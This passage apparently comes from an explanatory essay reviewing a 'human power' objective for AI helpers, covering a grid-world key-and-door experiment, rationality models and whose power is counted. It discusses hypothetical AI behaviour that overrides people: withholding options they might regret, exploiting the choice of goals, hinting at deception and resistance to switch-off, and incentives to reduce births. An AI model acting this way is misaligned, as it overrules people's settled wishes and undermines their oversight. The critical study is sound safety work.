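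In a variant, the robot must flip the switches it kept from one box before it can open the next, so it uses its power as well as holding it. If some switches could destroy the world, a softly maximising robot might flip one by mistake. It would eventually stop opening boxes because the expected damage would outweigh the gain to the person. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a robot's growing power is a problem when people's power grows too. The formula doesn't measure the robot's own power, so it doesn't limit the gap between the robot's power and people's. People who need the robot's cooperation to attain more are in a weak position if it stops cooperating.

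The robot may also withhold choices that people might regret. In an example from the 2025 version, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, but taking it would remove nearly all of that power. With 100 attainable goals and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. This protects someone in a passing crisis but also overrules someone with a settled wish, as Cannell accepted for the person who decides to die after five hundred years.

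The paper's answer to these worries is that such effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This assumes that the measure captures what matters about power, which is the point in dispute. For most people, having power over their lives includes being told the truth and being able to switch off a machine.

### A key, a door and five runs

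The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The earlier version reports one, in which a simulated person on a small grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot could open the door but did not know which square the person wanted, and treated every open square as a possible goal.

During training, the program first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal. It then kept this model fixed while the robot learned to raise the person's power, with $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\beta_r = 5$. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

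That is the desired result, whereas some of Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers failed to move aside. But the experiment included only one person, so it did not test the formula for combining people's power. The robot also had no chance to disable buttons or deceive anyone. Both the attractive and the troubling predictions rest on small calculations, and the evidence for each is about equally strong.

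### Modelling people and deciding who counts

Nearly every prediction depends on the robot's model of how people behave. If its estimate of a person's rationality rises from 2 to 3, the best menu grows from about six options to about 19, and if the estimate falls to 1, the menu shrinks to two. A robot that underestimates people's rationality would therefore give them less choice, and it might not discover its mistake, because they would have few chances to prove it wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that guarantees about the modelled person apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

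Training could also give a robot a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, of people or of their goals, a risk that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calls "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that wrongly believed people understood its labels would credit them with power they did not have.

The list of goals is just as important. If it treats every position of a cup as a separate goal, individual power has the same fault as channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham discuss making every possible state a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. They also suggest letting the robot learn which goals are likely and weighting them accordingly. That would answer much of Sen's objection, but it would bring back some of the risks of goal inference. Ruiz-Serra and co-authors, including Heitzig,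 add that a robot maximising this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals, and they do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

The designer must also decide whose power to include. A person missing from the sum is a bystander, and no value of $\xi$ protects them. Each birth lowers the aggregate. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1.00, and the birth of a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42. A robot that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to reduce it. If the designer drops the dead from the sum, each death raises the aggregate. Keeping them in with 0 bits removes the incentive to let people die, but not the incentive to reduce births. Heitzig and Potham's calculations use a fixed group of people, and they expect questions of population ethics and of who counts as human to arise when the group is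 very large.
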